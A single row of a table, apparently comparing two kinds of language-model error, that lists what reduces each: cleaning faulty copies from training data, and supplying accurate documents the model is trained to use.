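| What reduces it | Removing faulty copies from training data; training on examples where copying fails | Supplying accurate documents and training the model to use them |
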